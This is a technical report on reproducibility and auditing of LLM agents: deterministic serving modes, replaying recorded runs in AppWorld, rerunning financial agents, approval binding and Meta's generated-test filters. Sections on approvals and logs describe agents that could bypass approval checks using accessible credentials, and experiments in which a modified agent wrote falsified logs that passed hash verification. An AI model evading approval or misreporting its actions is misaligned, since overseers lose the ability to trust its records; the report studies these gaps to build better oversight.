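Two widely used open programs for running language models, vLLM and SGLang, now include deterministic modes. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) announced SGLang's version. According to SGLang's *Deterministic Inference*, the mode is off by default and accepts seeds for temperatures above zero. vLLM's *Batch Invariance* describes a similar feature, still in beta, that makes output independent of batch size and request order. It supports recent NVIDIA, AMD and Intel hardware.

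These modes can be slow because they use one cautious method for each operation in every situation. Xin and colleagues found that the modes took 1.67 to 10.3 times as long per token as the standard settings. The largest gaps arose when requests arrived faster than the server could process them, so they are a poor guide to the slowdown under a sustainable load. Zhao and colleagues report that batch-invariant kernels reduced throughput by up to 74%.

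Three research systems try to reduce the cost:

- CoRun keeps the ordinary fast kernels but always gives them a batch of the same size. It processes each new prompt alone, then fills any empty places in later batches with dummy entries. Its throughput was 15% to 324% higher than that of vLLM's batch-invariant mode, but it wastes most of its work when few requests are active.
- Detent starts from the observation that many fast kernels are already batch-invariant, and that the trouble comes from software that picks a different kernel when the batch changes. It fixes those choices in advance and took 1.04 to 1.17 times as long per token as the standard settings.
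- *LLM-42* (2026) generates text at full speed, checks it with a fixed order of operations, and goes back if the two disagree. It can do this for selected requests only, which would suit a pipeline that needs repeatable output for a few proposals. Xin and colleagues found it slower than Detent for live requests even when only 2% of them needed it, though they were testing a competitor to their own system.

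These guarantees are all narrower than the word "deterministic" suggests. Zhao and colleagues say CoRun's guarantee doesn't cover changes to the hardware, kernel version, number format or number of GPUs. Xin and colleagues report that, even with a pinned seed, the output of SGLang's deterministic mode changed in all 20 tests in which a request shared its batch with one that used a different sampling method.

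Cooper and colleagues address differences between GPUs by using kernels that perform the same additions in the same order on each type. The kernels cover the largest part of the calculation but not attention. In 11 of 12 combinations of model and benchmark, the three GPUs produced identical text. In the twelfth, the text differed on one problem, but the final answer was the same.

### What customers of hosted models can control

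A company that rents access to a model can't install kernels or choose which other requests share its batch. It can change only the settings that the provider accepts, and Anthropic has narrowed these for Claude users. Anthropic's *Release Notes* for August 2025 state that Claude Opus 4.1 accepts temperature or top_p (another sampling control), but not both together.

Opus 4.7 went further and returns an error if a request sets temperature to anything but the default, according to *Opus 4.7 Breaking Changes, Bedrock GA & Vision Guide* (2026), a guide for developers. In a support thread, *Opus 4.7 not functioning on Bedrock because of Temperature deprecation / 400*, staff at the code editor Cursor confirm that the model no longer accepts the setting and that their product was still sending it. OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many providers, ignores the setting for Opus 4.7,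 so the request succeeds.

The silent version is worse for a replay check because the log may show a temperature of zero that the run never used, as Khatchadourian's logs did. But losing the setting may matter less than it seems, since the guide also reports that, according to Anthropic, a temperature of zero never guaranteed identical outputs.

Anthropic's *What's new in Claude Opus 5.5* does not mention temperature. It instead describes an "effort" setting, which controls how much the model thinks before and during its answer. The default is medium, down from high in Opus 5, so a pipeline that leaves effort unset will behave differently after moving to the newer model. Users also can't turn thinking off, so more tokens could differ between runs before the visible answer begins.

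Replaying a saved conversation may not give the model the same input either. Opus 5.5 ties its stored thinking to the model and conversation that produced it. If a pipeline sends the conversation to a model that cannot read that thinking, the service removes the thinking and the request still succeeds. A team that replays old conversations on a new model should turn on the optional beta feature that reports these removals.

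OpenAI and Google have both offered seed settings for hosted models, but a seeded request on a shared server can still give different text. Support for a setting can also end between versions, as it did for temperature between Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, so it helps to check the documentation for the exact model and then test the setting. An engineer could send an open-ended prompt 20 times with one seed and 20 times with different seeds. If the first set varies as much as the second, the seed is not making the output more repeatable.

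A team that needs to regenerate responses exactly is better off running an open model in a deterministic mode on fixed hardware. If it only needs an exact record, it can store the responses. Otherwise it can follow *Causal Agent Replay*, which reports how often the agent's actions match on replay without claiming they always will.

### When a sound proposal fails regeneration

Xin and colleagues provide a good test of what a mismatch means because they changed only the load on the server. They gave two models 1,319 school mathematics problems under SGLang's standard settings with greedy decoding, sending them eight at a time, then 64 at a time, then all at once.

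| Model | Text changed | Final answer changed | Accuracy at the three loads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 790 problems (60%) | 33 (2.5%) | 93.7%, 93.9%, 94.0% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 484 problems (37%) | 16 (1.2%) | 94.7%, 94.9%, 94.6% |

A check that required identical text across the three runs would have discarded 60% of the Qwen model's solutions. About 96% of those reached the same final answer every time, and most of the answers were right. A check on the final answer alone would have discarded 2.5%. Accuracy barely changed, so about as many answers became right under a different load as became wrong.

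These problems are easy for both models. The AIME results suggest that more of the final answers will change on harder tasks with longer working.

A failed regeneration check may therefore mean only that two tokens were nearly tied and the server was busier the second time. A difference in wording does not justify withholding a proposal, and a finished patch can go straight to re-execution. If an agent's decision on a payment alert changes between runs, the agent probably had little basis for choosing, which is a good reason for a person to review the alert rather than discard it.

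With an open model, an engineer can check whether the batch caused the difference by repeating both runs in a deterministic mode. If the outputs still differ, something else has changed, such as a date in the prompt, a software version or the type of GPU.

But deterministic serving also removes most of regeneration's value as a filter. If the server always returns the same text for the same request, every proposal passes, including the wrong ones and those that depended on a near tie. The text also depends partly on configuration, and Xin and colleagues note that Detent's output can change when its fixed settings do. To find out which decisions are fragile, a team has to vary something on purpose, such as the seed at a temperature above zero or the wording of the prompt, and count how often the decision changes.

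## Playing back recorded agent runs in AppWorld

A pipeline that cannot get the same output twice from a hosted model can replay the first run from stored responses. In *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation*, Liu and Lu (2026) replayed 71 failed runs in AppWorld, a set of simulated everyday apps for testing agents. They counted between 42 and 70 of the runs as reproduced, depending on how they handled random numbers and what they compared.

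### What the recorder stores

Most of an agent program is ordinary code that does the same thing whenever it receives the same inputs. The inputs that can change between runs are model responses, tool results, random numbers and clock readings. A recorder has to save all of them and find the right value again during playback.

The system in *The Log is the Agent* stores each tool result under the tool's name and a hash of the arguments, and each model response under a hash of the request. The request hash covers the standing instructions, the messages, the model's name, the tool definitions and the required output format. Changing one word of the prompt changes the hash, so the stored response no longer matches.

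Clock readings and random numbers must be handled separately, because ordinary code can get them without calling a tool. The programmer has to take the time from the recorded event and new identifiers from a generator that always produces the same sequence. Nothing enforces these rules in advance, so a violation appears only when a later replay diverges.

A hash alone is not enough if the answer to a repeated request changes. Suppose an agent checks an account balance, makes a payment and checks the balance again. Both checks have the same name and arguments, but the second should return a smaller amount. *Chronicle* (Chawla and Koul, 2026) instead numbers the calls to each tool, so the second balance check receives the second stored balance. If the program calls a tool more or fewer times than in the original run, the replay stops with an error. The numbering doesn't detect a change in the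 order of calls to different tools if each tool still receives the same number of calls.

*Repair or Resample?* (Luan, Yu and colleagues, 2026) combines the two methods. Its software returns a stored response only if the request has both the expected position in the run and the expected content, and otherwise ends the replay.

### When a request has no match

An edited prompt or an overlooked clock reading can make the program send a request that isn't in the record. The system from *The Log is the Agent* handles such a request differently depending on the mode.

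In permissive mode, the system makes a live call when a request has no recorded match, and saves the response as part of a new run. This suits a developer who has edited one prompt and wants to see the effect, because only the affected calls cost money. It is a poor basis for a replay check because it can regenerate a run without anyone having chosen that. For example, if the code puts today's date in every prompt, no request will match the next morning, and every call will be live. A pipeline that uses permissive mode should at least count the live calls.

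In strict mode, the system runs the agent's code again, compares each new event with the recorded one, and stops at the first difference. A pass means the code and the record together reproduce the whole sequence of events.

An unmatched tool call is riskier than an unmatched model call, because a live call to a payment tool could pay a supplier twice. Seyedkazemi Ardebili's recorder ranks tools by how much they can change, from those that change nothing to those that affect things outside the system. During a replay, it replaces any tool above the permitted rank with a stand-in that changes nothing, unless the operator has explicitly allowed the real one.

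Some replays make live calls on purpose. Luan and colleagues follow the record up to a chosen step, then let the model and tools run freely. They tried to reproduce 536 failures of multi-agent systems, with three attempts at each. Starting from scratch reproduced the failure in 68% of attempts, and following the record first raised this to 81%. The later steps could still vary, which limits how much the record can help. The method also assumes that someone has reset any outside database that the agent changed.

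Playing back every recorded step cannot test a change to a tool, because the tool's new code never runs. In one of Chawla and Koul's examples, a customer asks for a trade worth about $1,000, and the agent sells 1,000 shares worth about $190,000. A developer then adds a limit to the trading tool. If the playback returns the tool's stored result, the oversized sale appears again whether or not the limit works. Chawla and Koul instead reuse the model's first response from the record and run the tool live.

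Chawla and Koul tried both methods on six recorded incidents. When the tool ran live, the faulty code failed and the repaired code passed every time, but when everything was played back, both versions failed. The incidents are small and use simulated models, and Chawla and Koul wrote the tests and the repairs together, so the perfect score shows only that the method can work. But the weakness of full playback follows from its design and would be the same in a larger system.

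### Seventy-one failed runs

AppWorld gives an agent simulated versions of apps such as Gmail, Spotify and Venmo. At each step, the agent writes Python code that calls the apps, then reads what the code prints. At the end, a checker tests whether the apps' databases meet the task's requirements.

Liu and Lu started from 147 archived runs by the May 2024 version of GPT-4o and replayed all 71 that had failed. They kept the model's code unchanged and made no new model calls. Each attempt ran the code against a fresh copy of AppWorld instead of using stored tool results, so the apps ran again. In this report's terms, the model's part was playback and the apps' part was re-execution.

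They replayed each run twice under each of two settings, for 284 attempts in total. The first setting, which they reconstructed from the archive, seeded the random-number generator with 123 once, at the start. The alternative reseeded it with 123 before every step.

A random number generator's seed fixes the sequence of numbers it produces, and each draw takes the next number. In Python, the sequence for seed 123 begins 0.052, 0.087, 0.407. AppWorld's login code draws a random expiry time for each access token, the string that proves a user has logged in to an app. In a simplified example, if the generator is seeded once, the first login uses 0.052 and the second uses 0.087, so the tokens differ. If the generator is reset before each step, both logins use 0.052 and produce the same token.

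Liu and Lu first required both attempts to match the original run's printed text, exact record of database changes, and checker's verdict, including how many tests passed and failed. They then dropped these requirements one at a time.

| What had to match | Reproduced, seed set once | Reproduced, seed reset before each step | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Printed text, database changes and verdict | 42 of 71 | 68 of 71 | 26 |
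| Database changes and verdict | 66 | 70 | 4 |
| Verdict only | 70 | 70 | 0 |

One run did not finish under either setting, even with a ten-minute limit, so its final state is unknown.

Repeated logins account for most of the gap of 26. All 41 runs with at most one login met the full standard under both settings. Of the 30 runs with more than one login, one met it when the seed was set once and 27 met it with resets. In 25 runs, the first mismatch was printed text that varied with a token's expiry. Liu and Lu ran the rest of the recorded code after these mismatches, and 24 of the runs ended with the original database changes and verdict, while the other was the run that never finished.

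The audit does not justify ignoring printed text in a pipeline, because it held the agent's code fixed. A live agent reads the text before it writes the next step, so a different message could change what it does.

The remaining four runs printed the right text and received the right verdict but changed the databases differently. Changes written differently can produce the same final data, so Liu and Lu also compared the rows themselves. They found differences in rows in the phone app's database and in password-reset codes. The verdict was still correct, because the checker tests the task's requirements rather than every field.

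Checking only that a replay gets the same verdict is an especially weak test here, because every original run had failed, and a replay can fail in the same way while leaving different data behind.

AppWorld's checker points part of the program at a different copy of the databases, so a pipeline that exports the data after the check can save the wrong data. Saving the changes before running the checker avoids this mistake, which would have reduced the totals from 42 to 35 and from 68 to 58.

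### The same end state, then a different next step

One run contained 65 steps, 20 logins and 1,365 requests to the apps. It met the full standard under both settings, and the table rows in the two replayed copies also matched. Liu and Lu then added the same call to each copy, at the same simulated time, to send a password-reset code to a given email address. Both copies returned the same success message, but they wrote different rows to the Spotify and Gmail databases because they had generated different codes.

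The two generators were at different positions in their sequences, which the comparison had not included. When Liu and Lu gave both generators the same new seed just before the call, the difference disappeared. Both results occurred in each of the two pairs they ran.

Each code would be valid for its own copy, so the difference alone is not an error. It would cause one if a later recorded step entered the other copy's code.

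In the same run, the tokens also differed in a way that affected what the agent could do. All 20 logins had produced the same token with resets, but 20 different tokens with the seed set once. The comparison of printed text did not cover the other 19 logins because the run's code printed only the first token. Liu and Lu added a short program that logged out with the latest token and then tried to create a playlist with the first. The app refused in the copy with a single token, because logging out had cancelled it, but created the playlist in the other copy, where the first token still worked.

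To confirm the cause, they made the latest token equal to the first in both copies, and both rejected the request. When they made the tokens different, both accepted it, although a technical failure left only one complete pair for that test. A later action can therefore succeed in one replay and fail in another, even when both replays pass the same check.

In *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) found a similar problem in another agent benchmark, whose tools can fail at random. They saved 24 mid-run states and continued each one with a fixed script instead of a model. They then restored five identical copies of each state, using the same seed as the live run. The copies always agreed with one another but differed from the live run in 9 of the 24 states when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20% of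 the time.

The live run had already used part of its random sequence before the save, whereas the copies started the sequence from the beginning. Saving and restoring the random number generator's position removed every difference. The final grade never changed, so a check on the grade would have missed the problem. Comparing the copies only with each other would also have missed it, so a pipeline has to compare a replay with the original run.

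The remedy is to save the random number generator's internal state with the databases, instead of relying on the seed alone. Resetting the generator before every step worked well in AppWorld, perhaps because the original software did something similar, but it is not a general substitute. Liu and Lu do not claim to have established how the original software handled random numbers.

Their totals are not replay rates for agents in general, because they come from one old version of AppWorld, one model and one set of failures, and many of the runs are variants of the same task. The audit left out the 76 successful runs, although a reviewer is more likely to receive a proposal from a run that appears to have succeeded. Liu and Lu chose the password and token tests because they were revealing, so those tests show that hidden state can matter but not how often it does. They found no differences in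 12 runs from another benchmark, the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, but most of the calls there were simple file operations.

### When the stored inputs are out of date

Even a perfect playback reproduces the world only as it was when the recorder saved it. Rhodes and Kang (2026) make this limit explicit in *Proof of Execution*, which proposes a way to certify what an agent did. Their replay reads captured tool results instead of current ones, so it establishes that the record is internally consistent, but not that outside data, tools or models are still the same.

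Suppose an agent looks up a vendor on Monday, finds it in good standing and proposes paying its invoice. The company blocks the vendor on Wednesday. A playback on Friday reuses the result of Monday's lookup, so the agent's code proposes the same payment and the playback passes, as it would a year later.

A pipeline can handle this with two separate checks. The first plays back the run with stored inputs to test the record. The second then repeats the important lookups live and compares the results with the stored values. If one replay mixed live and stored values, a mismatch could come from either a gap in the record or a change in the vendor's status, and those call for different responses.

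Rhodes and Kang also point out that a validator cannot detect an undeclared input from the record alone. If the agent's code read a vendor list that nobody declared, the record may still look complete. To find the missing input, someone has to inspect the code or run it with outside access switched off.

### Carrying out what the reviewer approved

A stored record also helps after the review, because the pipeline should carry out the stored version of the patch, message or payment that the reviewer approved. If the pipeline regenerates the proposal, the result may be something the reviewer has never seen, since even greedy decoding can give different text and an agent run again may take a different action.

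The pipeline also has to hold back the action itself during the first run, or the reviewer may be asked to approve a payment the agent has already sent. *The Log is the Agent* notes that a tool that changes the outside world does so the first time it runs, whatever happens in later replays.

*Guarded Commits* (Bindschaedler, Kossmann and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to tie the approval to the action. When the reviewer approves a proposal, the system saves a hash of it together with the evidence on the screen and the version of the company's approval policy. Just before the action, a separate program checks that the hash and policy version still match and that the workflow passed through the required review. If someone has changed even one character of the proposal since the approval, the hash differs and the program does not act. If the reviewer edits the proposal, the approval applies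 to the edited version.

This works only if the agent can't act by another route. Bindschaedler and colleagues therefore give only the checking program the password or access key for the final action. They warn that coding tools such as Claude Code and Cursor typically run commands where the user's credentials are accessible, so an agent could merge a change without the check.

Their only evidence comes from reconstructing approvals from 271,035 records of code review, translation and writing assistance. When a record contained a hash, the reconstructed proposal matched it, but no company used the system to approve live actions. Seyedkazemi Ardebili's recorder also links an approval to a hash of the proposal. It requires different signing keys for the proposer and the approver, though he notes that one person could hold both.

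*Beyond Approved Actions* (2026) describes a system that ties each approval to the current state of the relevant data as well as to the instruction itself. If a reviewer approves payment of invoice 4711 and the company then blocks the vendor, the approval lapses. A hash of the payment instruction alone would not catch this change, because the instruction stays the same. Each approval also works only once, so the agent cannot reuse it to pay the invoice again.

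## Rerunning financial agents on the same case

To find out whether an agent would reach the same decision again, an engineer has to give it the same case and call the model again, since playback alone can't show this. Khatchadourian of IBM developed a framework for doing this with financial agents, the Determinism-Faithfulness Assurance Harness (DFAH). Determinism here means that the agent repeats itself, and faithfulness means that the information it retrieved supports its decision. His replay experiments measure only determinism.

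Khatchadourian (2026), in *DFAH-Bench*, applies the framework to newer models. They usually repeated their decisions, but they often took different steps to reach them.

### From the decision to the full path

The agents work on two kinds of case. In compliance triage, the agent receives a payment alert and can check a sanctions list, look up the customer's profile and calculate a risk score. In data operations, it receives a database record that breaks a rule, such as a trade with a negative price. The agent can look up details, reference values and earlier repairs, and it can test a repair, apply one or escalate the record to a person. Khatchadourian wrote the cases himself, and the tools are simulated.

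An engineer can compare two runs of such an agent at several levels:

| Level | Two runs match if they have | Differences the comparison misses |
|---|---|---|
| Decision | the same final label | Everything the agent did beforehand |
| Set of tools | the same tools, in any order | Order and repeated calls |
| Order of tools | the same sequence of tool names | What the agent asked each tool |
| Arguments | the same sequence of names and inputs | Changes in the tools' replies |
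| Full path | the same names, inputs and results, in order | Calls that the recorder left out |

Before comparing inputs, the software sorts the field names and removes extra spaces, so formatting alone does not cause a mismatch. It leaves the order of lists unchanged and treats the number 100 and the text "100" as different. It keeps each input attached to its tool's name, because a sanctions check and a profile lookup could both take the same company name. It compares results by their hashes.

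Each level from the set of tools to the full path adds a requirement, so agreement can only stay the same or fall. The decision is not part of this sequence, and in some of the older compliance cases Khatchadourian analyses, the agent called the same tools in the same order but reached a different decision. He suggests that teams who see this inspect the inputs, the tool outputs and the code that extracts the label from the model's answer.

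### The July 2026 reruns

In July 2026, Khatchadourian ran GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5 three times each on 50 compliance and 50 data-operations cases. All 600 runs finished, but ten left incomplete records. He had decided beforehand to keep a model's runs on a case only if all three records were usable. The ten incomplete records came from ten different sets of three, so he dropped 30 runs and kept 570. This left Claude Sonnet 5 with 44 data-operations cases, one fewer than his planned minimum.

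The table gives modal agreement, the share of runs that produced the most common result, averaged over cases.

| What had to match | GPT-5.6 Terra | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Decision | 95.1% | 94.2% |
| Order of tools | 69.4% | 66.9% |
| Order of tools and arguments | 51.5% | 45.0% |
| Results alone | 54.3% | 56.9% |
| Full path | 51.5% | 45.0% |

Agreement on the full path is the same as agreement on names and arguments because the simulated tools always gave the same reply to the same request. With live data, the same request could return different results. Agreement on results alone is about 3 points higher than on the full path for GPT-5.6 Terra and about 12 points higher for Claude Sonnet 5, because different requests sometimes returned the same information.

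The path figures overstate repeatability, because modal agreement across three runs cannot fall below 33%, even if no two runs match. Claude Sonnet 5's score of 45.0% means that it took the same path on all three runs in at most 18% of cases. For GPT-5.6 Terra, the limit is 27%. The same arithmetic shows that their decisions matched on all three runs in at least 83% and 85% of cases. A replay check that required three matching decisions would therefore pass most of these proposals, but requiring three matching paths would discard most of them.

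In case DQ-003, from the data-operations set, the agent used the same tools and reached the same decision when rerun, but it requested something different in one lookup and retrieved different evidence. A coarser check that compared only the decision and the tool names would have missed this difference.

A hypothetical case shows why this could matter. A bond's price fails a check, and the agent recommends holding the record back. In one run, the agent asks the reference tool for the bond's closing price, and in another it asks for the issuer's name. Both runs use the same tool and reach the same recommendation, but only the first has any evidence about the price.

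In case DQ-001, which concerns a negative trade price, Khatchadourian found that the agent gave the same label each time but varied its lookups and its calls to the escalation tool. In a live system, two runs with the same label could therefore differ in whether they alerted a person to the problem.

Outsiders can check the July totals but not the individual runs, because Khatchadourian has not released the detailed records. The DQ-003 records are also unavailable.

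### Harmless flexibility or missing evidence

A varying path may be harmless. An agent ends up with the same information whether it checks the sanctions list before or after the customer's profile. The full-path comparison is also strict, since one reworded search in a run of six calls makes the whole path a mismatch.

*How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (Yagubyan, 2026) instead gives partial credit when two runs use similar sequences of tools. Yagubyan ran six models ten times on each of 19 office tasks, such as finding an email and scheduling a meeting with its sender. For each pair of runs, he counted the insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one sequence of tool names into the other. He divided this count by the length of the longer sequence and subtracted the result from one. If one run searches, looks up a contact and schedules a meeting, and another skips the lookup,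 the sequences differ by one edit out of three steps, so their similarity is 0.67.

Average similarity between runs was 0.87 for the sequence of tools and 0.69 for the arguments. Of the two, only variation in the tools predicted failure. The agents succeeded 90% of the time where their tool sequences were most consistent and 61% of the time where they were less consistent. Yagubyan concludes that differences in arguments, such as searching for "alice" instead of "Alice", are harmless.

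This result follows partly from his marking scheme, which counts a run as wrong if the agent omits a required tool but checks only certain key arguments against expected patterns. A different search phrase therefore does not count against a run unless it worsens something else the scheme measures. The models are also older than those in the July reruns, and all ran at a temperature of 1.0, which encourages variation. The study supports tolerating some differences in wording, but it does not show that an agent can safely look up a different customer.

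How much variation to accept also depends on the work. Rabanser and colleagues found that agents were more consistent in the kinds of action they took than in the order they took them. They note that when the order varies between runs, compliance is harder to audit and the agent can fail in different ways, but that repeating the same path may be undesirable in open-ended creative work.

For a payment alert, a team can often tell whether a difference between runs matters by listing what the decision requires. If company policy says that nobody may dismiss an alert without a sanctions check, a run that skips the check is faulty even if every other run skips it too. Two runs that make the check at different points both satisfy that policy. Khatchadourian proposes sorting paths that change between runs into documented harmless variation, possible control failures and unresolved cases. Someone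 who knows the task would have to do the sorting. Khatchadourian has not tested whether the categories help reviewers, and independent experts have not assessed whether the path changes in his experiments would have mattered financially.

Until a team has such a list, it makes more sense to show the reviewer a path difference than to discard the proposal because of it. The reviewer of DQ-003 could see which lookup changed and decide whether the evidence was sufficient.

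### Agents that repeat every step

Some agents do repeat their paths. In Khatchadourian's older experiments, the open model Qwen 3.5, running locally, handled 100 cases eight times each. For each case, it made the same decision and used the tools in the same order every time. In a separate test, local models exactly repeated a fixed workflow of four tools.

This contrast does not show that local models are more dependable. A fixed workflow leaves the agent few choices, while an agent that decides which information to look up can vary in more ways. The experiments also differed in their models, settings and recording methods, so they cannot isolate the cause. A company that needs an agent to follow the same steps every time could still write those steps into the program instead of leaving them to the model.

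An agent that makes no tool calls would also score 100% for path agreement, because two empty paths match, even though it looked nothing up. Two other local models, Granite 3.3 and Mistral 7B, made no recorded tool calls in 1,344 of the older runs. Khatchadourian excluded these models from his main comparison. A pipeline could instead require a minimum set of calls before it calculates agreement.

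An agent can also repeat its decisions because it makes the same one in nearly every case. Claude Sonnet 4 gave the same decision on all three runs in 84% of data-operations cases, but used tools in the same order in only 26%. In 49 of the 50 cases, its most common decision was to quarantine the record. Two runs on the same case agreed about 89% of the time, but labels assigned at random in the same proportions would have agreed 86% to 89% of the time. The agreement is therefore barely better than chance, and most of it comes from how often the agent quarantines records.

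Averages can also make decisions and paths look equally stable when they are not. With GPT-OSS 20B, an open model from OpenAI, decision agreement was 1 percentage point lower than path agreement on compliance cases and 1.2 points higher on data-operations cases. Averaged over both tasks, the gap was 0.1 points. A case with a stable decision and a changing path can offset one with the opposite pattern, so a team needs to look at individual cases.

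Another weakness of the older records is that, when the program could not find a valid label in a model's answer, it substituted the last label on its list without recording the substitution. Two unreadable answers could therefore count as matching decisions. For Gemini 2.0 Flash, decision agreement exceeded path agreement by five points, but Khatchadourian calculates that 16 unfavourable substitutions in 300 runs would eliminate the gap, and the actual number is unknown. In the newer experiments, the program assigns no label when it cannot read the answer.

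### When every record omits the same call

All these comparisons assume that the records are complete. If three runs each make three calls, one of them to the risk-score tool, and the recorder drops that call each time, the three records will match, each listing the same two calls. Further reruns will not reveal the omission as long as the recorder keeps dropping that call.

Khatchadourian tested this with two small local models, Qwen 3.5 and Granite 4.1. He ran each model three times on each of eight cases, for 48 runs, then deliberately deleted the same calls from the repeated records. Agreement on both decisions and paths remained perfect.

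Checking each record against a list of required tools caught some deletions but missed 24 altered records because the deleted calls were optional. Comparing each record with a second log, written by the part of the program that carries out tool calls, flagged every deletion and raised no false alarms on the unaltered records. If a pipeline requires the two logs to match before it measures agreement, the incomplete records receive no score.

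However, the same running program produced both logs, so one fault could remove a call from both. The second log would also miss any action that bypassed the program. Because Khatchadourian made the deletions himself, his test cannot show how often recorders lose calls in practice.

In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) found such losses in software they had not altered. SWE-agent, a widely used program that lets a language model work on code, accepts only one tool call at a time. If the model sends three in one reply, SWE-agent rejects the reply and asks for a single call, but records neither the reply nor the rejection. It also fails to record some calls it rejects because of an invalid argument. In 19 of 28 runs with GPT-5.5, the saved record lacked tool calls that the model had requested.

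These gaps make the record an incomplete account of what the model tried to do. They do not mean that the agent acted in secret, since a rejected call may never have reached a tool. Dai and colleagues found misleading gaps or errors in 33 of the 365 unaltered records they checked, nearly all of them from SWE-agent.

They found the gaps by keeping a separate log, outside the agent software, of its traffic with the model and the processes it started. An entry that appears only in the outside log points to an omission, and one that appears only in the agent's record points to a fabrication. In one test, they made a single change to each of 66 records. The comparison caught 64 of the changes and flagged none of 84 unaltered records. They had fixed the rules before collecting any of these records, which makes the result more convincing, although they chose the types of alteration themselves.

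Reading the records carefully was much less effective. On another set of 115 pairs, Claude Sonnet 5 identified 49% of the altered records and wrongly flagged 5% of the originals. Human readers, by majority vote, identified 37% and wrongly flagged 10%.

A digital signature does not solve the problem either, because it protects a record only from changes made after it was written. Dai and colleagues modified a coding agent so that it omitted or invented text as it wrote its log. A chain of hashes, in which each entry depends on the one before it, protected the log, but all 28 false logs passed verification.

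Auditors have long distinguished between whether the events in a record happened and whether the record is complete. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Yue Zhao and colleagues, 2026) applies this distinction to a constructed example. An agent's signed log lists three emails sent outside the company, while the mail server's log lists four from the same account. The signature is valid, but it does not explain the fourth email. The mail server's log alone cannot show that the agent sent the fourth email, because a person might have used the agent's account.

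Yue Zhao and colleagues also prove that the agent's own log alone can never confirm that it always had approval. Two different histories can leave the same log. In the first, every email had approval, and in the second, the agent also sent an unapproved email that it did not record. Anyone who reads only the log cannot tell the two histories apart, so they cannot safely confirm the claim in either case. One well-documented violation refutes the claim, but confirming it requires an outside record that would have captured any violation.

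For the payment agent, the sanctions service could keep its own list of requests. Before comparing the runs with one another, the pipeline would check that list against the agent's record for requests that appear in only one of them.

### The same wrong decision three times

Even a complete record of a repeated decision doesn't establish that the decision follows the rules. In a small example from the deletion test, Granite 4.1 was required to escalate any difference of 1,000 cents or more. Given a difference of 2,000 cents, it chose to investigate instead on all three runs, with perfect decision and path agreement.

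Khatchadourian studied this problem on a larger scale with two gates, models that decide whether an agent may carry out an action. The actions came from a simulated bank's customer service. One gate was DeepSeek v4.1 Flash, a general language model that wrote out its decision. The other was Jev, a commercial service that picks one option from a fixed set and gives a probability for each option.

Both gates had instructions to block an action if the evidence showed that a rule forbade it, send it for review if required evidence was missing, and otherwise allow it. In one example, the bank's referral offer closed to new referrals on 15 September 2025. The right answer was to allow the referral if a tool gave the date as 13 September, block it if the tool gave 17 September, and send the case for review if the date was unavailable.

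Khatchadourian built 108 situations of this kind and submitted each to both gates three times. A few requests produced no usable decision, so the totals vary slightly.

| Measure | DeepSeek gate | Jev gate |
|---|---|---|
| Modal agreement | 93.1% | 98.7% |
| Decisions that matched the rule | 82.6% | 54.5% |
| Situations with the same wrong decision three times | 9 | 46 |
| Allowed although evidence was missing | 6 of 107 | 36 of 108 |
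| Allowed although forbidden | 2 of 103 | 0 of 106 |
| Blocked although permitted | 0 of 106 | 40 of 107 |

The Jev gate was more consistent but less accurate than the DeepSeek gate, so a team that chose between them on agreement alone would pick the less accurate one. The agreement figures imply that if a pipeline passed only decisions that were the same on all three requests, roughly 45% of the Jev gate's passing decisions would be wrong, compared with about 11% of the DeepSeek gate's.

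In 70 of its 146 wrong decisions, the Jev gate blocked an action that it should have sent for review, which made no immediate difference because the action would not have gone ahead in either case. If only errors that wrongly allowed or stopped an action count, the error rate is 24% for the Jev gate and 2.5% for the DeepSeek gate. The difference remains large, but one person constructed the situations from six types of rule, and no other expert has checked the labels. Khatchadourian also could not rule out that a provider had returned stored answers to repeated requests, which would inflate agreement.

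In one referral task, the Jev gate gave consistent answers without a fact it needed, allowing the referral in all 40 requests that contained no date. When the date showed that the offer had expired, it allowed 18 of 20 requests that included the agent's written reasoning, but only one of 20 without it. The DeepSeek gate blocked all 40 expired referrals, but when the date was missing, it allowed 20 requests, sent three for review and gave no usable answer to the other 17. Removing the reasoning also shortened the input, so this single task cannot establish that the reasoning itself caused the Jev gate to allow expired referrals. The difference still gives engineers a reason to test a gate with and without the agent's reasoning.

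The gates also reduced how much work the agent completed. Khatchadourian scheduled 270 attempts at banking tasks for each of three setups. The agent completed 121 with only basic checks on the form of each action, 81 with the DeepSeek gate added, and 70 with the Jev gate added. The few unknown outcomes could not change this order. Because the actions had no independent labels, it is unclear from these totals how many refusals were justified.

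The gates never evaluated many of the refused actions. The program stopped an attempt after the third refused action, which happened 71 times with the DeepSeek gate. In 67 of those attempts, every refusal occurred because the input exceeded a size limit, so the gate never received the proposed action. The same was true of 57 of the 108 attempts stopped with the Jev gate. Logging these only as refusals would make the gates appear far stricter than they were, so a pipeline should record rejected proposals separately from those it never evaluated.

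## Five test runs before engineers review generated unit tests at Meta

Generated unit tests are easier to replay than a financial agent's decisions because they only need to be run again. A unit test is a short program that calls one small piece of code and compares the result with an expected value, a comparison called an assertion. *Automated Unit Test Improvement using Large Language Models at Meta* (Alshahwan, Chheda and colleagues, 2024) describes TestGen-LLM, an early industrial system that ran each generated test five times before sending it to an engineer. Meta used it in late 2023 to extend the tests for its Instagram and Facebook apps.

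### Four filters

TestGen-LLM gives a language model an existing test class (a group of tests for one part of the program) and prompts it to write more tests. Each new test must then pass four filters.

First, a generated test must build, which rules out a test that calls a nonexistent function. Second, it must pass on its first run. A failure might mean the test has found a bug, but Alshahwan and colleagues consider it more likely that the model wrote a wrong assertion. The software cannot distinguish the two cases, so it discards the test. Third, the test must pass on all five executions, which is the replay check. Fourth, it must add line coverage by running at least one line of the program that no existing test runs.

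Alshahwan and colleagues tried this on 86 test classes from two Instagram products. Their abstract gives the results as shares of generated tests, but their detailed results are counts of classes with at least one new test that passed the checks.

| Filter | Classes with at least one surviving test |
|---|---|
| Builds | 75% |
| Also passes all five executions | 57% |
| Also adds line coverage | 25% |

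The success rate was much lower for individual tests than for classes, because the system could make many attempts on one class. At the events where Meta's engineers used TestGen-LLM, 1,321 of 32,531 attempts (4%) passed all the filters. Without the filters, engineers would have had to read about 25 attempts for every one that met the conditions.

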